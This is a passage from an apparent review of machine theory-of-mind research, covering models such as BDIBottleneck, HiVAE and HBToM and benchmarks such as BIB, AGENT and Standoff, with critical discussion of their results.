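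Trait-ToM's advantage in a false-belief test was small too. As in the original experiments, the researchers measured how much a swap changed an agent's future locations and compared this with the change each observer predicted. For agents with a 5-by-5 view, the correlation between the real and predicted changes was 0.912 for the ToMnet and 0.932 for Trait-ToM. The differences for the other fields of view were smaller.

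The generated weights also reflected properties for which Trait-ToM had no labels. On a two-dimensional map that places similar sets of weights close together, the weights clustered by search strategy and field of view. The clusters for the two strategies lay close together when agents had a 9-by-9 view, because agents that see so much seldom have to search, so the two kinds behave alike. The weights also clustered by preferred colour, but this is less informative because Trait-ToM was trained with preferences and intentions as labels.

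Nguyen and colleagues then used the observers to help an agent with a false belief. The agent saw the door of its preferred colour and went to collect the key, but the doors changed places as soon as it picked the key up. An assistant that could see the whole maze received the observer's predictions and could tell the agent which action to take, but it was penalised for each instruction. The agent always obeyed, and it reached its goal more often with help than alone. The best assistant had learned by trial and error with Trait-ToM's predictions. It succeeded more often than the equivalent assistant that used ToMnet's predictions, and it intervened less.

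The assistant corrects the agent's steps but not its belief. It cannot predict what the agent would do if told where the door was, because Trait-ToM has no separate quantity for the agent's belief about the door. Changing the character embedding alters all the generated weights.

### A model with separate slots for desires and beliefs

Doering and colleagues built their model of simulated pedestrians to make such edits possible. The simulator has 24 places, four for each of six activities, such as studying or getting food. A pedestrian's desires are 24 probabilities, adding up to one, of choosing each place if it believed they were all open. Its beliefs are 24 yes-or-no values for whether each place is open. Every place is open, so the only possible false belief is that a place is closed.

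Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian chooses food on 40 per cent of its walks and divides those walks among four cafés in the proportions 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the pedestrian believes the first café is closed, the simulator removes that option and scales up the other proportions to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The probability of a walk to the first café falls from 0.20 to zero, and the probability of a walk to the second rises from 0.12 to 0.24.

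The model, called BDIBottleneck after the belief-desire-intention account of action, processes three kinds of evidence with separate transformers:

1. Ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian produce an estimate of its desires.
2. Five recent walks, together with the summary of the earlier ones, produce an estimate of its beliefs. If a pedestrian used to visit a café and has stopped, it may think the café has closed.
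3. The part of the current walk seen so far produces a summary of 64 numbers.

A final network, the goal head, predicts the destination from the 24 estimated desires, the 24 estimated beliefs and the summary of the current walk. It receives no other information about the pedestrian's history. Each of the 48 estimates refers to a known place, so a researcher can change one and run the goal head again.

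The training labels included the true desires and destinations as well as the beliefs, but the model had to infer all three when tested. It trained on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with eight different sets of beliefs among them.

### How well the model predicts destinations

Doering and colleagues compared BDIBottleneck with a hand-written Bayesian model that estimates a pedestrian's preferences from the places it has visited and correctly assumes that pedestrians take nearly shortest paths. With half of the current walk visible, BDIBottleneck was 36.3 per cent accurate and the Bayesian model 34.8 per cent. The difference is about seven of the 480 test walks, too few to establish that either is better. For new pedestrians, the Bayesian model was more accurate, at 40.4 per cent against 36.1.

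With the entire walk visible, the Bayesian model's accuracy was 93.1 per cent and BDIBottleneck's was 55.6 per cent. At the end of the walk the pedestrian is standing at its destination, so a rule that named its current location would always be right. BDIBottleneck averages its information over all the steps, which dilutes the last step, and it receives no signal that the walk has ended. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 58.5 per cent, when the last tenth of the walk was hidden.

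A fairer test compares BDIBottleneck with a network that has the same three transformers and the same desire and belief labels, but whose goal head reads the transformers' summaries directly. Halfway through the walk, this network scored 31.5 per cent, almost five points below BDIBottleneck. In a later rerun with five random seeds, however, it scored 25.3 per cent and BDIBottleneck scored 19.6. When the researchers made false beliefs more common, the two scored almost the same. The separate slots do not appear to improve accuracy reliably, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that they do. They present the ability to edit the slots as the model's distinctive contribution.

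### Most of the estimated beliefs are unreliable

The desire estimates improved steadily during training, and their KL divergence from the true desires fell from 0.69 to 0.22. The belief estimates matched the true beliefs on 76.1 per cent of entries. Answering "open" every time would have been right on 86.5 per cent, because the pedestrians think that only 13.5 per cent of places are closed.

Doering and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score for the places that pedestrians believe are closed. F1 combines precision (how many of the places the model marks as closed are ones the pedestrian believes closed) and recall (how many of the believed-closed places the model finds):

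F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model's F1 was 33.3 per cent. The researchers compare this with answering "open" every time, which scores zero. Answering "closed" every time has a precision of 0.135 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 24 per cent, so the model is only modestly better than a guess that uses no evidence.

In a separate test, the researchers made false beliefs more common, and F1 rose from 39 to 52 per cent. They conclude that the original score was low largely because the data contained few places that pedestrians believed were closed. But in the new test pedestrians believed that 29.8 per cent of places were closed, so answering "closed" every time would score 46 per cent. The model's lead over that rule shrank from about 15 points to 6.

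Some of these beliefs, like the blind agents' favourite colours, don't affect behaviour, so an observer can't infer them. A pedestrian that never exercises will stay away from the gym whether or not it thinks the gym is open. The training labels still cover all 24 places, so the observer has to predict a belief about each one.

### What happens after an edit

To edit a desire, Doering and colleagues replaced the 24 estimated desires with a profile for another activity and kept everything else the same. One kind of profile was the average of the model's own estimates for walks with that activity. The other was artificial, with equal desire for the activity's four places and none for the rest. To edit a belief, they marked the pedestrian's real destination as closed and the other three places for the same activity as open. They did this only for walks to one of the pedestrian's three favourite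 places. With half the walk visible, the average changes in predicted probability, in percentage points, were:

| Edit | Predicted probability of | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires set to another activity's average profile | That activity's places | +15 | +14 |
| Desires set to that activity's places only | That activity's places | +34 | +33 |
| Real destination marked closed | That destination | −1.5 | −2.4 |
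| Real destination marked closed | The activity's other places | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Editing a desire moves the prediction in the intended direction for nearly every pairing of activities. For example, replacing a desire to attend class with a desire for food moves the prediction towards the cafés.

The belief edits also move the prediction in the right direction, but by far too little. The destination's probability falls by only one or two points. It should fall to zero, because a pedestrian in the simulator never walks to a place that it believes is closed. The drop for familiar pedestrians is statistically uncertain once the analysis treats each of the 15 pedestrians, rather than each walk, as one observation (p = 0.052). The drop for new pedestrians remains clear (p = 0.0006).

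Doering and colleagues describe an edit as an intervention in a causal model, in which desires and beliefs jointly determine the goal and the goal determines the path. They argue that changing a slot and rerunning the goal head gives the effect of the intervention "by construction". The construction guarantees that information flows from the belief slots to the prediction, but the goal head still has to learn the right response, and the small changes indicate that it has not done so for beliefs.

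### A belief slot that the predictor hardly uses

The researchers also trained a version without belief estimates. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the full model's, and slightly higher at several stages of the walk. Removing only the desire estimates made the predictions much worse.

A shuffling test supports the same conclusion. Giving the goal head another pedestrian's estimated beliefs changed its predictions by a KL divergence of only about 0.002, while setting every belief to "open" changed them by 0.024. The small effect of shuffling suggests that the estimated beliefs vary little between pedestrians, or that the goal head gives them little weight. By contrast, when Rabinowitz and colleagues shuffled the ToMnet's character embeddings, its predictions became worse than uniform guessing.

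Doering and colleagues argue that this is not a weakness of the belief slots, because false beliefs affect few places and the slots are meant to allow edits rather than to improve accuracy. The first point is only partly convincing. In every set of beliefs that includes a closure, the pedestrian thinks that two or three of an activity's four places are closed. If all activities were equally common, about one walk in five would be for such an activity. On those walks, knowing the pedestrian's beliefs would rule out at least half of the possible destinations, so accurate belief estimates should have helped.

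The poor estimates may also explain the weak edits. The goal head was trained on the model's estimated beliefs rather than the true ones. If an estimate of "closed" is often wrong, the goal head can reduce its loss by giving that estimate little weight, and it will still do so when a researcher sets the value by hand. Training the goal head partly on the simulator's true beliefs would test this explanation. The model's belief slot can be edited, but it hardly improves the model's predictions, and the edits greatly understate the effect of a belief.

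### Comparing edits with a new walk

Checking that an edit moves a prediction in the right direction is a weak test, so Doering and colleagues also compared the edited model with an edited simulator. They stopped each walk halfway, changed the pedestrian's desires or beliefs as represented in the model, and recorded which destination the model then rated most likely. Separately, they made the same change to the simulated pedestrian and had it choose a destination again.

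When false beliefs were rare in training, as usual, the two choices agreed 8 to 10 per cent of the time after either kind of edit, compared with about 4 per cent by chance. When false beliefs were more frequent in training, agreement was 18 to 22 per cent after desire edits but only 6 to 8 per cent after belief edits. The pedestrian's new choice was among the model's top five destinations in 33 to 47 per cent of cases. That is reliably more often than when the researchers shuffled the choices among comparable walks, but the predictions were still far from accurate.

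In this test, marking the original destination as closed raised its average probability by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points when false beliefs were rare and lowered it by about one point when they were more frequent.

Part of the disagreement arises because the prediction itself is difficult. In another check, the simulator generated a complete new walk for the pedestrian with its changed mind, and the model was given the first half without any edits. Even with this new behaviour to learn from, it correctly predicted the new destination only 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

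The edits also depend on the researchers' stated assumptions that pedestrians act on desires and beliefs of this form, pursue one goal per walk and keep the same beliefs throughout it. Unlike the penalised ToMnet, which separated species and preferences without labels, the model learns these categories from the simulator's labels, which do not exist for people. The same group's HiVAE model instead learns a hierarchy of hidden variables. BDIBottleneck's desire and belief outputs have one slot for each of the 24 known places, so the model could not represent a desire to go to a new café or a belief that it was closed.

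## Tests in situations unlike the training data

Three later benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) leave whole kinds of situation out of the training data, unlike most of the tests described so far. Their designs come from experiments with infants and animals.

### Comparing two outcomes

The main method is violation of expectation. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the hand to reach for the ball wherever it was.

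The unexpected outcome in this study looks more like the earlier reaches, because the hand moves in the same direction as before. An infant that reacted only to new movements would therefore look longer at the expected outcome, the opposite of what an infant tracking the goal of the reach would do. A test that measures only predictive accuracy may not separate the two explanations in this way.

Tests of neural networks measure prediction error instead of looking time. The network processes several episodes of an agent's behaviour, called familiarisation trials, and then two possible continuations. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), Gandhi and colleagues record the network's largest single-step error in each continuation. The answer is correct if the unexpected continuation produces the larger error, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A score far below 50 per cent means that the network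 consistently follows a wrong rule.

### What the Baby Intuitions Benchmark contains

BIB consists of short animations of simple shapes moving around a gridworld, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and one test trial. The 28,000 training episodes show only expected behaviour, in four kinds of situation:

- An agent walks to a single object, going round any barriers (10,000 episodes).
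- An agent stands close to two objects and always takes the same one (10,000).
- An agent takes a single nearby object, and at some point another agent replaces it (4,000).
- A green barrier shuts an agent in. The agent puts a key into a lock, which removes the barrier, and then walks to an object (4,000).

The test episodes recombine these elements. In the preference test, for example, the agent has to walk a long way to the object it prefers. The network never trains on an agent that does this, but it can learn about long walks from the single-object episodes and about preferences from the episodes with two nearby objects.

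Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks that, like the ToMnet, compress the familiarisation trials into a character embedding. Two of them use behaviour cloning (BC) to predict the agent's next movement. BC-MLP encodes each step of a trial separately, while BC-RNN reads the steps in order. The third, Video-RNN, predicts the next frame of the animation. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each network judged correctly:

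| Test | The more surprising outcome | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The objects have changed places, and the agent goes to the old place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Several agents | The familiar agent, rather than a new one, goes to the other object | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to the other object although it could reach its favourite | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
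| Efficiency, same path | The agent repeats an old detour that it no longer needs | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency, same duration | The agent takes a detour that lasts as long as the efficient path | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency, two histories | A detour by an agent that used to be efficient, rather than by one that never was | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Key, no barrier | The agent fetches the key although there is no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
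| Key, harmless barrier | The agent fetches the key although the barrier blocks nothing | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Key, blocking barrier | The agent fetches the key when it does not need it, rather than when it does | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The networks score above 90 per cent on three tests. These require no knowledge of the particular agent, because a general rule that agents take the shortest path to an object is enough to answer them. When the answer depends on the agent's past behaviour, as in the tests of preference, several agents and two histories, most scores are close to chance.

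The networks made different errors on the preference test. In about 70 per cent of trials, the two recurrent networks predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whichever object it had chosen before. BC-MLP scored only 26.3 per cent because it had learned that the agent preferred a place. The agent's favourite object always appeared in roughly the same area during familiarisation, and when the objects changed places, the network still predicted that the agent would go to that area.

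Gandhi and colleagues suggest that distance caused part of the problem. In the training episodes about preferences, both objects are next to the agent, so the trials are short, and a recurrent network may not generalise to the longer walks in the test. But BC-RNN had also learned less in training. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues trained the same kinds of network again for *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023) and found that BC-RNN's error on the episodes with two nearby objects was about ten times BC-MLP's. BC-RNN's chance-level score may reflect poor learning as much as poor generalisation.

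### The same animations with infants

The benchmark's expected answers came from earlier infant studies, most of which used richer displays, such as live actors or puppets. Stojnić and colleagues showed BIB's own animations to 11-month-old infants over video calls. Their preregistered main experiment included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each of six tasks.

The infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected outcome in only two of the six tasks, one where an agent went to a new object in the old place (p = 0.049) and one where an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). A smaller first experiment with 26 infants had found the same two effects. The other four tasks produced no significant difference, and with several agents the infants tended to look longer at the outcome meant to be less surprising.

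The researchers offer possible reasons for these null results. The new agent appeared only in the supposedly less surprising outcome, so it may have attracted attention just because it was new. Changes to the walls may have made the test maze seem like a different place, where the agent's old goal might not apply. The infants had also never handled the key and may not have understood what it did. In earlier studies, infants recognised the purpose of a tool when it was familiar or when they had tried it themselves.

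The networks matched the infants poorly. On the preference task, none of them treated the agent's goal as an object. Stojnić and colleagues also converted looking times and network errors to a common scale and measured the distance between them over all six tasks. The networks' distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a dummy model that always output no difference between the outcomes was closer to the infants, at 0.143. The infants' small average reactions on several tasks lower the dummy's distance, which makes this a weak measure of similarity.

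One of the study's claims is stronger than its data. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new maze. But the infants' looking times in that task did not differ significantly (p = 0.119). The claim depends on finding no significant difference between that task and the one with the efficient agent, and noisy measurements could also produce that result.

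The networks' apparent successes also need careful interpretation. They scored 74 to 82 per cent on the inaccessible-goal test despite failing to track preferences. Stojnić and colleagues point out that a network could score this well by learning that agents go to objects and that walls block their way. An agent's walk to an object is easier to predict when only one object is within reach than when two are, so the error is larger with two objects even if the network ignores the agent's past.

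### Later solutions to the benchmark

The highest of these scores belong to a model with hand-written assumptions about agents. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended Bayesian inverse planning so that it could learn about an individual over several trials. In their model, HBToM, each agent has a probability of choosing each object and an efficiency β, and the model infers both. Given a goal, the agent chooses actions with probability

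π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal from state s if the agent starts with action a. β sets how strictly the agent keeps to the shortest path, as in the 2009 model of Baker and colleagues. If an agent wanders through eight trials, its estimated β is therefore low, and another detour would not be surprising.

Preferences work similarly. Suppose that the prior treats a blue and a red object as equally likely favourites and counts as one imaginary choice of each. After eight walks to blue, the probability of another is (1 + 8)/(2 + 8) = 0.9. HBToM's measure of surprise about goals is the largest change in the goal probabilities during the test trial. With these invented numbers, it gives:

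| Test trial | P(blue) at the start | P(blue) once the goal is clear | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent goes to blue | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Familiar agent goes to red | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| New agent goes to red | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Familiar agent goes to red, with blue walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from a rule that removes unreachable objects and rescales the remaining probabilities. This ordering gives the right answers to the tests of preference, several agents and inaccessible goals. HBToM also measures changes in its estimate of β and how poorly the whole model explains the agent's actions. It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so a strong surprise on any one measure makes the whole trial implausible.

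HBToM scored 96.0 per cent on efficiency, 98.5 on instrumental actions (those with the key) and more than 99 on the other three groups of tests. The networks had to learn from animations, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave HBToM the positions of the objects and the rules for movement, keys and locks, and tuned its plausibility scores on synthetic data. They acknowledge that this preparation becomes harder in realistic environments. HBToM's success shows that the benchmark's principles are enough to solve it, and that eight trials contain enough evidence about an agent. It does not show that HBToM reacts as infants do, since the infants distinguished the outcomes in only two of the six tasks.

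In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold applied a video transformer that matched the infants' reactions more closely than the earlier recurrent networks had. But its errors showed that it tended to exploit peculiarities of the data.

*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces IRENE, a model that represents each scene as a graph instead of a grid of pixels. A graph neural network processes the agent, the objects and their relations, and a transformer summarises the familiarisation trials. Bortoletto and colleagues report the best results so far on three of BIB's five groups of tests, with an improvement of up to 48.9 per cent. That improvement must be relative to weaker models, because HBToM had already scored at least 96 per cent on every group. Unlike earlier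 networks, IRENE could link a preference to a particular agent, and it was better at distinguishing efficient agents from inefficient ones. A network that has to learn about agents from examples therefore need not fail these tests.

### Holding out whole scenarios in AGENT

The networks in BIB began with pixels, so a failure could come from poor vision as well as from poor reasoning about agents. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, largely removed that problem in their main experiments by giving each model the true positions and sizes of everything in the scene. Their 3D animations show an agent that walks, jumps and climbs, in four scenarios:

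- *Goal preferences.* An agent that chose one of two objects should choose it again, even if the objects change places.
- *Action efficiency.* An agent that jumped over a wall should stop jumping once the wall has gone.
- *Unobserved constraints.* An agent jumps behind a screen. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle that explains the jump.
- *Cost-reward trade-offs.* An agent climbs a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up at a similar obstacle in front of another. It should choose the first object when both are available.

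Each scenario has two to five types of trial, designed to detect models that rely on different simple rules. For example, one type of efficiency trial includes a path straight through a solid wall, to detect a model that always favours the straightest path.

The researchers compared two models, ToMnet-G and BIPaCK. ToMnet-G is a ToMnet with a graph neural network as its input stage. It predicts the agent's path, and its surprise is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. BIPaCK rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator and uses Bayesian inverse planning to infer the agent's rewards and movement costs from the familiarisation videos.

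To check their labels of which videos were surprising, Shu and colleagues asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the videos were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten people rated each of 240 test trials, and each person saw only one version of a trial. In every pair, the version labelled surprising had the higher average rating, while a single rater would order about 91 per cent of pairs correctly. The videos show animated shapes, and predicting what adults will do is a separate problem.

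The models then faced three versions of the test. In the first, training covered every type of trial. In the second, the researchers trained a separate model for each scenario and left out one type at a time. In the third, they left out a whole scenario. The figures are percentages of correctly ordered pairs:

| Judge | Held out of training | Preferences | Efficiency | Constraints | Trade-offs | All |
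|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | – | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| ToMnet-G | Nothing | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| BIPaCK | Nothing | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| ToMnet-G | One type | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
| BIPaCK | One type | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| ToMnet-G | One scenario | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| BIPaCK | One scenario | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

When nothing is held out of training, ToMnet-G is about as accurate on average as a single adult, but it does less well on some preference trials. It scored 100 per cent on both types of trial in which a harder obstacle stands in front of the less preferred object. When the obstacles were equal and only the agent's earlier choice could show which object it preferred, ToMnet-G scored 57 and 67 per cent. Shu and colleagues conclude that the network had learned that agents avoid the harder obstacle.

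The results on trials with a path through a wall suggest that ToMnet-G learned a similar rule. When the researchers left these trials out of training, the model scored only 5 per cent on them, so it nearly always rated the impossible path as less surprising. In the remaining efficiency trials, the surprising path is a needless jump or detour. A rule that favours straighter paths gives the right answer in those trials but the wrong one in almost every held-out trial. The 5 per cent score is better evidence of such a rule than 50 per cent would have been, because guessing would also score about 50 per cent.

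On trade-off trials, ToMnet-G scored 75 per cent after training on the other three scenarios, but 48 per cent after training on the other type of trade-off trial. The 75 per cent is an average of 95 per cent on trials where a harder obstacle protects the less preferred object and 55 per cent on trials where the obstacles are equal. Avoiding the harder obstacle would again explain most of this success.

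BIPaCK's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers held out types or scenarios. This is an advantage, but its planner already assumes that agents weigh rewards against costs, which is the principle that determines the correct answers. BIPaCK also needs an accurate 3D reconstruction and a model of the physics, which may not be available outside a simulation. ToMnet-G had to learn planning and physics from 1,920 training trials, and Shu and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of physical scenes first. The comparison therefore shows what this network failed to learn from a small dataset, but it doesn't establish that learned observers in general have the same limits.

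### Competition for hidden food

Neither BIB nor AGENT tests false beliefs, which their designers leave to later work. Animal research offers many tasks that could test them. In *Social cognition paradigms ex machinas*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 tasks from human and animal studies, each with several variants, as candidates for a common gridworld. They described competitive feeding in detail. In this task, a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food and can benefit from knowing what its rival has seen.

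*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) is a gridworld version of that task, with a player and an opponent in place of the two chimpanzees. The two are on opposite sides of five boxes. One large and one small treat go into the boxes and may later move. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view, while the player sees every event. The boxes are nearer to the opponent, so it wins if both choose the same one. The network chooses the player's box, so it is more than an observer, but to choose well it must work out where the opponent will go.

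One of the harder trials runs as follows:

1. The large treat goes into box 1 while the wall blocks the opponent's view.
2. The wall opens, and the opponent sees the small treat go into box 2.
3. The wall closes, and the two treats change places.
4. The opponent goes to box 2, where it saw the only treat it knows about. That box now holds the large treat, so the player should take the small one from box 1.

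The rule "take the large treat if the opponent does not know where it is" gives the wrong answer here because the opponent's false belief about the small treat leads it to the large one.

For each treat, the opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about its location. This gives nine combinations. The researchers also generate matching trials without an opponent. Varying the order, timing and position of the events produces 47,040 trials. The network is a convolutional LSTM with no special component for beliefs. It receives five successive views of the scene and chooses one of the five boxes.

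After training on the full range of trials, the network chose correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. It could have learned a separate rule for each situation, so Michelson and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that it reasons about beliefs. They therefore trained it on every trial without an opponent and only one of the nine combinations with an opponent. The most natural choice is the combination in which the opponent knows where both treats are, which matches what chimpanzees experience before the real test.

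This network did not generalise well to opponents that were ignorant or mistaken. Across the training sets, accuracy was generally near perfect on new combinations where the correct choice was the same size of treat as in the trained combination, and low on the others. The researchers conclude that the network tended to learn shallow patterns instead of drawing inferences about the opponent.

The training data do little to teach the network any other behaviour. If every opponent knows where both treats are, the rule "take the small treat when there is an opponent" is always correct, and what the opponent saw makes no difference. Unlike a chimpanzee, which has years of experience with lines of sight, this network starts with none. The ToMnet trained without swaps had at least been given examples of agents whose behaviour depended on what they had seen.

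A fairer test added three kinds of opponent to training: one that knew both locations, one that was mistaken about both and one that knew neither. The opponent's beliefs now mattered, but accuracy on the six mixed combinations still generally varied with the size of the correct treat.

The hardest combination for networks trained on other cases was an opponent with no belief about the large treat and a false belief about the small one. In 34.5 per cent of these trials, the opponent goes to the large treat by accident. The player should then take the small treat, so always taking the large one would be right only 65.5 per cent of the time. In later work, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda divide a rule-based solution into parts and replace them with neural networks to find out which abilities a network can learn from narrow experience.

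### What an environment must contain

These results suggest two conditions for learning about a mental state from behaviour. The state must vary in the training episodes and change what agents do, and no simpler cue may predict that change equally well. The log loss used to train the ToMnet makes both conditions precise. Let a be the agent's action, x the visible situation, c a simple cue and z the mental state. The most that an observer can gain by tracking z as well as c is

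loss with x and c − loss with x, c and z = I(a; z | x, c)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information z adds about the action when x and c are already known. It is zero if every opponent has the same knowledge, as in the narrowest Standoff training set, or if the cue and the mental state always lead to the same prediction.

A cue that is usually right leaves little to gain. Suppose that an agent's belief fully determines which of two boxes it opens, and that a cue such as "the nearer box" predicts the choice with the accuracy shown:

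| Accuracy of the cue | Loss with the cue alone | Loss with the belief | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

A designer can increase the gain by adding episodes in which the cue and the belief point to different boxes. AGENT's trials with equal obstacles do this for preferences, and Standoff's exchanges of treats for beliefs. The test set should also include such episodes and report their scores separately, because an overall average can hide poor results on them. ToMnet-G averaged 84 per cent on preferences but scored 57 per cent on the trials where only the agent's past choice was informative.

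A network can still fail in new situations when its training data meet both conditions. BIB's training episodes with two nearby objects meet them for learning preferences, because the agent always takes the same object while that object's position varies. BC-MLP learned to predict those choices, but when the objects were further away, it predicted that the agent would go to the old location. Adding training episodes with objects at intermediate distances would help show whether the longer walks caused this failure or the network had never learned a preference it could apply elsewhere.

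## Larger worlds and acting teammates

Researchers can scale up a gridworld observer by enlarging its world, by giving it more varied agents to predict, or by making it act alongside them. A larger world has longer routes and more possible goals, and a more varied population has more kinds of behaviour to tell apart. In both cases the observer can still learn from recordings. An observer that acts has a further problem, because its actions change the behaviour it must predict.

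### A campus instead of a grid

*HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) moved goal prediction from small grids to a map of a real university campus, with 3,185 nodes joined by 9,000 connections. In the simulation, 100 pedestrians with different preferences among destinations each made 1,000 journeys, always by the shortest path. The observer is given the first part of a journey and estimates the probability that each node is the destination.

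HiVAE makes this prediction in four steps:

1. A transformer reads the nodes visited so far and averages its output over the steps.
2. A graph attention network reads the map. It describes each node partly through its neighbours and learns how much weight to give each one.
3. A small network merges the two results into one summary, h.
4. Three latent variables (quantities that the network infers and that do not appear in the data) follow in sequence, and together they determine the probabilities of the destinations.

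The researchers name the latent variables after beliefs, desires and intentions. The desire variable depends on h and the belief variable, and the intention variable depends on h and both of the others. As in the penalised ToMnet, each variable is Gaussian and the training loss includes a KL penalty. The loss also includes a reconstruction term, meant to make each variable carry useful information.

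These names describe intended roles, and Doering and colleagues say that the latent variables are not tied to actual mental states. The simulated pedestrians all plan on the same correct map, so they have no false beliefs for the first variable to capture. Three levels predicted destinations better than two or one, but the improvement may come from the capacity that an extra level adds to the network.

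The researchers scored the predictions with the Brier score:

Brier = Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the predicted probability of destination i, and y_i is 1 for the true destination and 0 for the others. With three possible destinations and predictions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.14 if the first is correct and 1.14 if the second is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong destination scores 2. Equal probabilities for all 3,185 nodes score almost exactly 1. The average scores, by the share of the journey that the observer had seen, were:

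| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Extended Bayesian model | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| LSTM | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| ToMnet | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| HiVAE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

HiVAE's lead is very large, but its score only falls from 0.104 to 0.102 during the journey. Many destinations are usually still possible after the first quarter of a shortest path, and only a few remain possible near its end, so an observer that infers the goal from the route should improve along the way. A model would score 0.10 if it named the right destination with certainty on 95 per cent of journeys and a wrong one with certainty on the rest. It is surprising that HiVAE does this well after a quarter of the route, and that its errors persist when the pedestrian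 has nearly arrived.

Overlap between the training and test journeys may explain part of the result. The researchers split each pedestrian's journeys 70/30 between training and testing, so all 100 pedestrians appear in both sets. The same start and destination also tend to produce the same shortest path, and the 70,000 training journeys amount to about 22 for every node on the map, so many test journeys could be copies or near-copies of training journeys. Information about the destination may also reach the model through something other than the visible path. A simple check would be to show HiVAE only the starting node. If it still scored about 0.10, it would not be inferring goals from movement. The researchers call using only shortest paths a key limitation and plan to let pedestrians choose among the five shortest routes.

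The baselines are also weak. For most of the journey, the two recurrent networks score worse than they would by giving every destination equal probability, which means they put high probability on wrong destinations. Even when the pedestrian has almost arrived, the ToMnet scores 0.72, about what it would score by giving the true destination a probability of 0.15 and spreading the rest thinly over the others. Doering and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the ToMnet to the campus map, so its poor score may be due more to the adaptation than to the design.

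They tested significance on ten held-out journeys, comparing HiVAE with the extended Bayesian model rather than the ToMnet. HiVAE was better on all ten (p < 0.01), so the difference on such journeys is unlikely to be due to chance. The test does not address copied routes or variation between training runs.

In another test, each pedestrian passed close to its least preferred destination on the way to its favourite. HiVAE kept the probability of the unwanted destination low, while the other models raised it as the pedestrian approached. The researchers attribute this to HiVAE's use of past preferences. But they also say that HiVAE treats all agents identically, and they leave individual embeddings like the ToMnet's to future work. HiVAE could therefore have learned which destinations are popular in general, but not which ones a particular pedestrian dislikes.

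A last test changed the pedestrians' preferences after training. HiVAE's score rose by only 0.02 to 0.03, and the ToMnet's fell slightly. The researchers expected no change in the simpler Bayesian model's score, because that model uses only the current path. But its score rose by 0.84 at 95 per cent of the journey, so the new journeys may have differed from the old ones in more than the pedestrians' preferences.

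### How acting changes the data

HiVAE's pedestrians and the ToMnet's gridworld agents behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. A teammate does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cooks meet at a narrow gap in a kitchen. The partner steps back with probability 0.9 if the other cook advances, and with probability 0.1 if the other cook waits. In the recorded games, the other cook advanced 80 per cent of the time. A network that predicts the partner from past events alone learns the average:

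P(step back) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An observer that takes the other cook's place might rely on the estimate of 0.74 and wait for the partner to move. But once it waits, the true probability that the partner moves is 0.1, so the two cooks may stand facing each other. More recordings of the same players would only make the 0.74 estimate more precise.

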